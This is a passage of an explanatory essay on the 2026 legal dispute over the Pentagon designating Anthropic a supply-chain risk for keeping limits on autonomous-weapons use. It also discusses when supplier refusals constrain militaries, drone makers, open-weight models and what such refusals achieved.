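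Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", meant deliberate and deceptive acts, and that Congress had not intended the law to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. The majority's reading seems very broad, because every developer decides in training what its model will refuse to do, and a secretary could therefore describe almost any of them as a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the ruling left contractors uncertain.

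Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For the time being, Anthropic's victory in California could not restore its defence business, as Michael said after that ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

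### Who should decide what an army may do?

Trump and Hegseth objected to a private company having any say over military operations. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can't remove the head of Anthropic, as they can a president who uses weapons badly. An army also needs to know that the software it plans an operation around will work. Michael testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called the company in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect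 of new red lines".

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei had confirmed to the department that he did not object to that one. Its lawyer argued that a government that disliked the product could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Some of the government's supporters accepted part of this argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised the California decision for underrating the uncertainty that such a vendor creates, but agreed that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business".

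The argument about elected officials is therefore a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to penalise a company that offers to leave. The argument also depends on elected officials having settled what is lawful, but Congress has passed no law on how autonomous a weapon may be. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the department would decide most of that question itself.

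Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, shared the concern about unaccountable companies but drew a different conclusion. On the day of the deadline, he said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to put the limits into law. His institute had organised the 2018 pledge, so he was not against companies making promises. Google's change of mind supports his view, because a limit that lasts only while a board approves of it protects the public poorly. A law would also solve Anthropic's problem with the contract. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, or the United States joined a treaty that did, "all lawful uses" would no longer include them, whichever company supplied the model.

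### When does a supplier's refusal work?

A developer's refusal can keep a capability from an army only if the army cannot easily buy it elsewhere. Anthropic was in an unusually strong position because, before the dispute, it was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to DW. Even so, the government gave itself six months to replace Claude and could keep using it in the meantime. The deadline roughly shows how long the government expected the refusal to inconvenience it. A company with several equal competitors would probably cause less delay.

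The state must also be unable to compel or punish the supplier. Hegseth's two threats show why this is difficult. The government loses little by excluding a supplier that is easy to replace, and it has more reason to compel one that is hard to replace. Lawfare noted that the administration apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act in favour of the designation and the ban. No court has therefore decided whether that law could force a company to remove restrictions from an AI model.

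Anthropic feared the punishment would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them. The appeals court nevertheless refused in April to suspend the exclusion, calling the harm "a relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had other customers and could afford to sue, but a start-up that sold only to the Pentagon would probably have had to give in. In China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, a company could hardly expect to win such a case.

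Finally, other suppliers have to refuse too, because the government needs only one to accept. As with cooperation on safety, unanimous refusal becomes less likely as the number of companies grows. Companies also watch what happens to the first one that refuses. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In the terms Askell and colleagues used for safety cooperation, the designation lowered b, the payoff to a company that keeps its standards when its rivals don't.

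The companies could try to improve these odds by refusing together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. AI companies that wanted only limits on use, and no extra money, would have a better defence, but they would still be competitors agreeing on terms of sale to a customer.

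### Drone makers and state laboratories

Even if every leading AI laboratory refused to help, armies could still build many autonomous weapons. A drone that recognises a tank and dives at it needs only a small vision program that runs on a cheap chip, not a large model such as Claude or ChatGPT. Engineers can adapt published object-recognition software for the purpose. Large models are more relevant to planning attacks, combining intelligence and perhaps directing groups of weapons. The appeals court described a way of using Claude to identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch a strike, but an army has other ways to automate those steps.

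The companies that make armed drones have little reason to join a pledge. Google could give up Maven and still sell advertising, but an attack-drone maker that gave up weapons would have no business left. Some might accept a rule that a person must approve each shot, but their customers in Ukraine and Russia want drones that keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. A manufacturer that refused to sell such drones would lose orders to one that did.

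Developers' promises are even less able to restrain state laboratories, because the government that wants the weapon also employs the researchers. An individual scientist can resign, as some Google employees did, but the laboratory can't refuse the government that owns it. Its work is often secret, so colleagues elsewhere may not know there is anything to protest.

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of its ability to refuse military users. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version for military intelligence work. Meta called this use unauthorised. A few days later, it made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

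### What the refusals achieved

The refusals had some effect. Google stayed out of weapons work for almost seven years and gave up the chance of a very large contract. Its employees also showed that the people who build AI can put pressure on their company from inside, and a government would find that pressure harder to punish than a contract clause. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers competed with it.

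Anthropic kept both of its limits. It lost its defence contracts but kept some influence in Washington. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in the spring, during the litigation. Her March injunction had also reduced the fear that Anthropic would become what WIRED, quoted in Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, called "an industry pariah".

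The dispute also left a useful public record. Government lawyers had to explain in court what they wanted from an AI supplier, and the emails showed officials and a company exchanging draft wording on autonomous weapons for three months. Before that, the department had used Claude in classified work under a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. Legislators who want to write that limit into law can cite this as evidence that a military can get a good deal of value from AI while accepting the limit on a particular system. It doesn't prove that an army could do without such weapons, since the department could have been developing them with other software.
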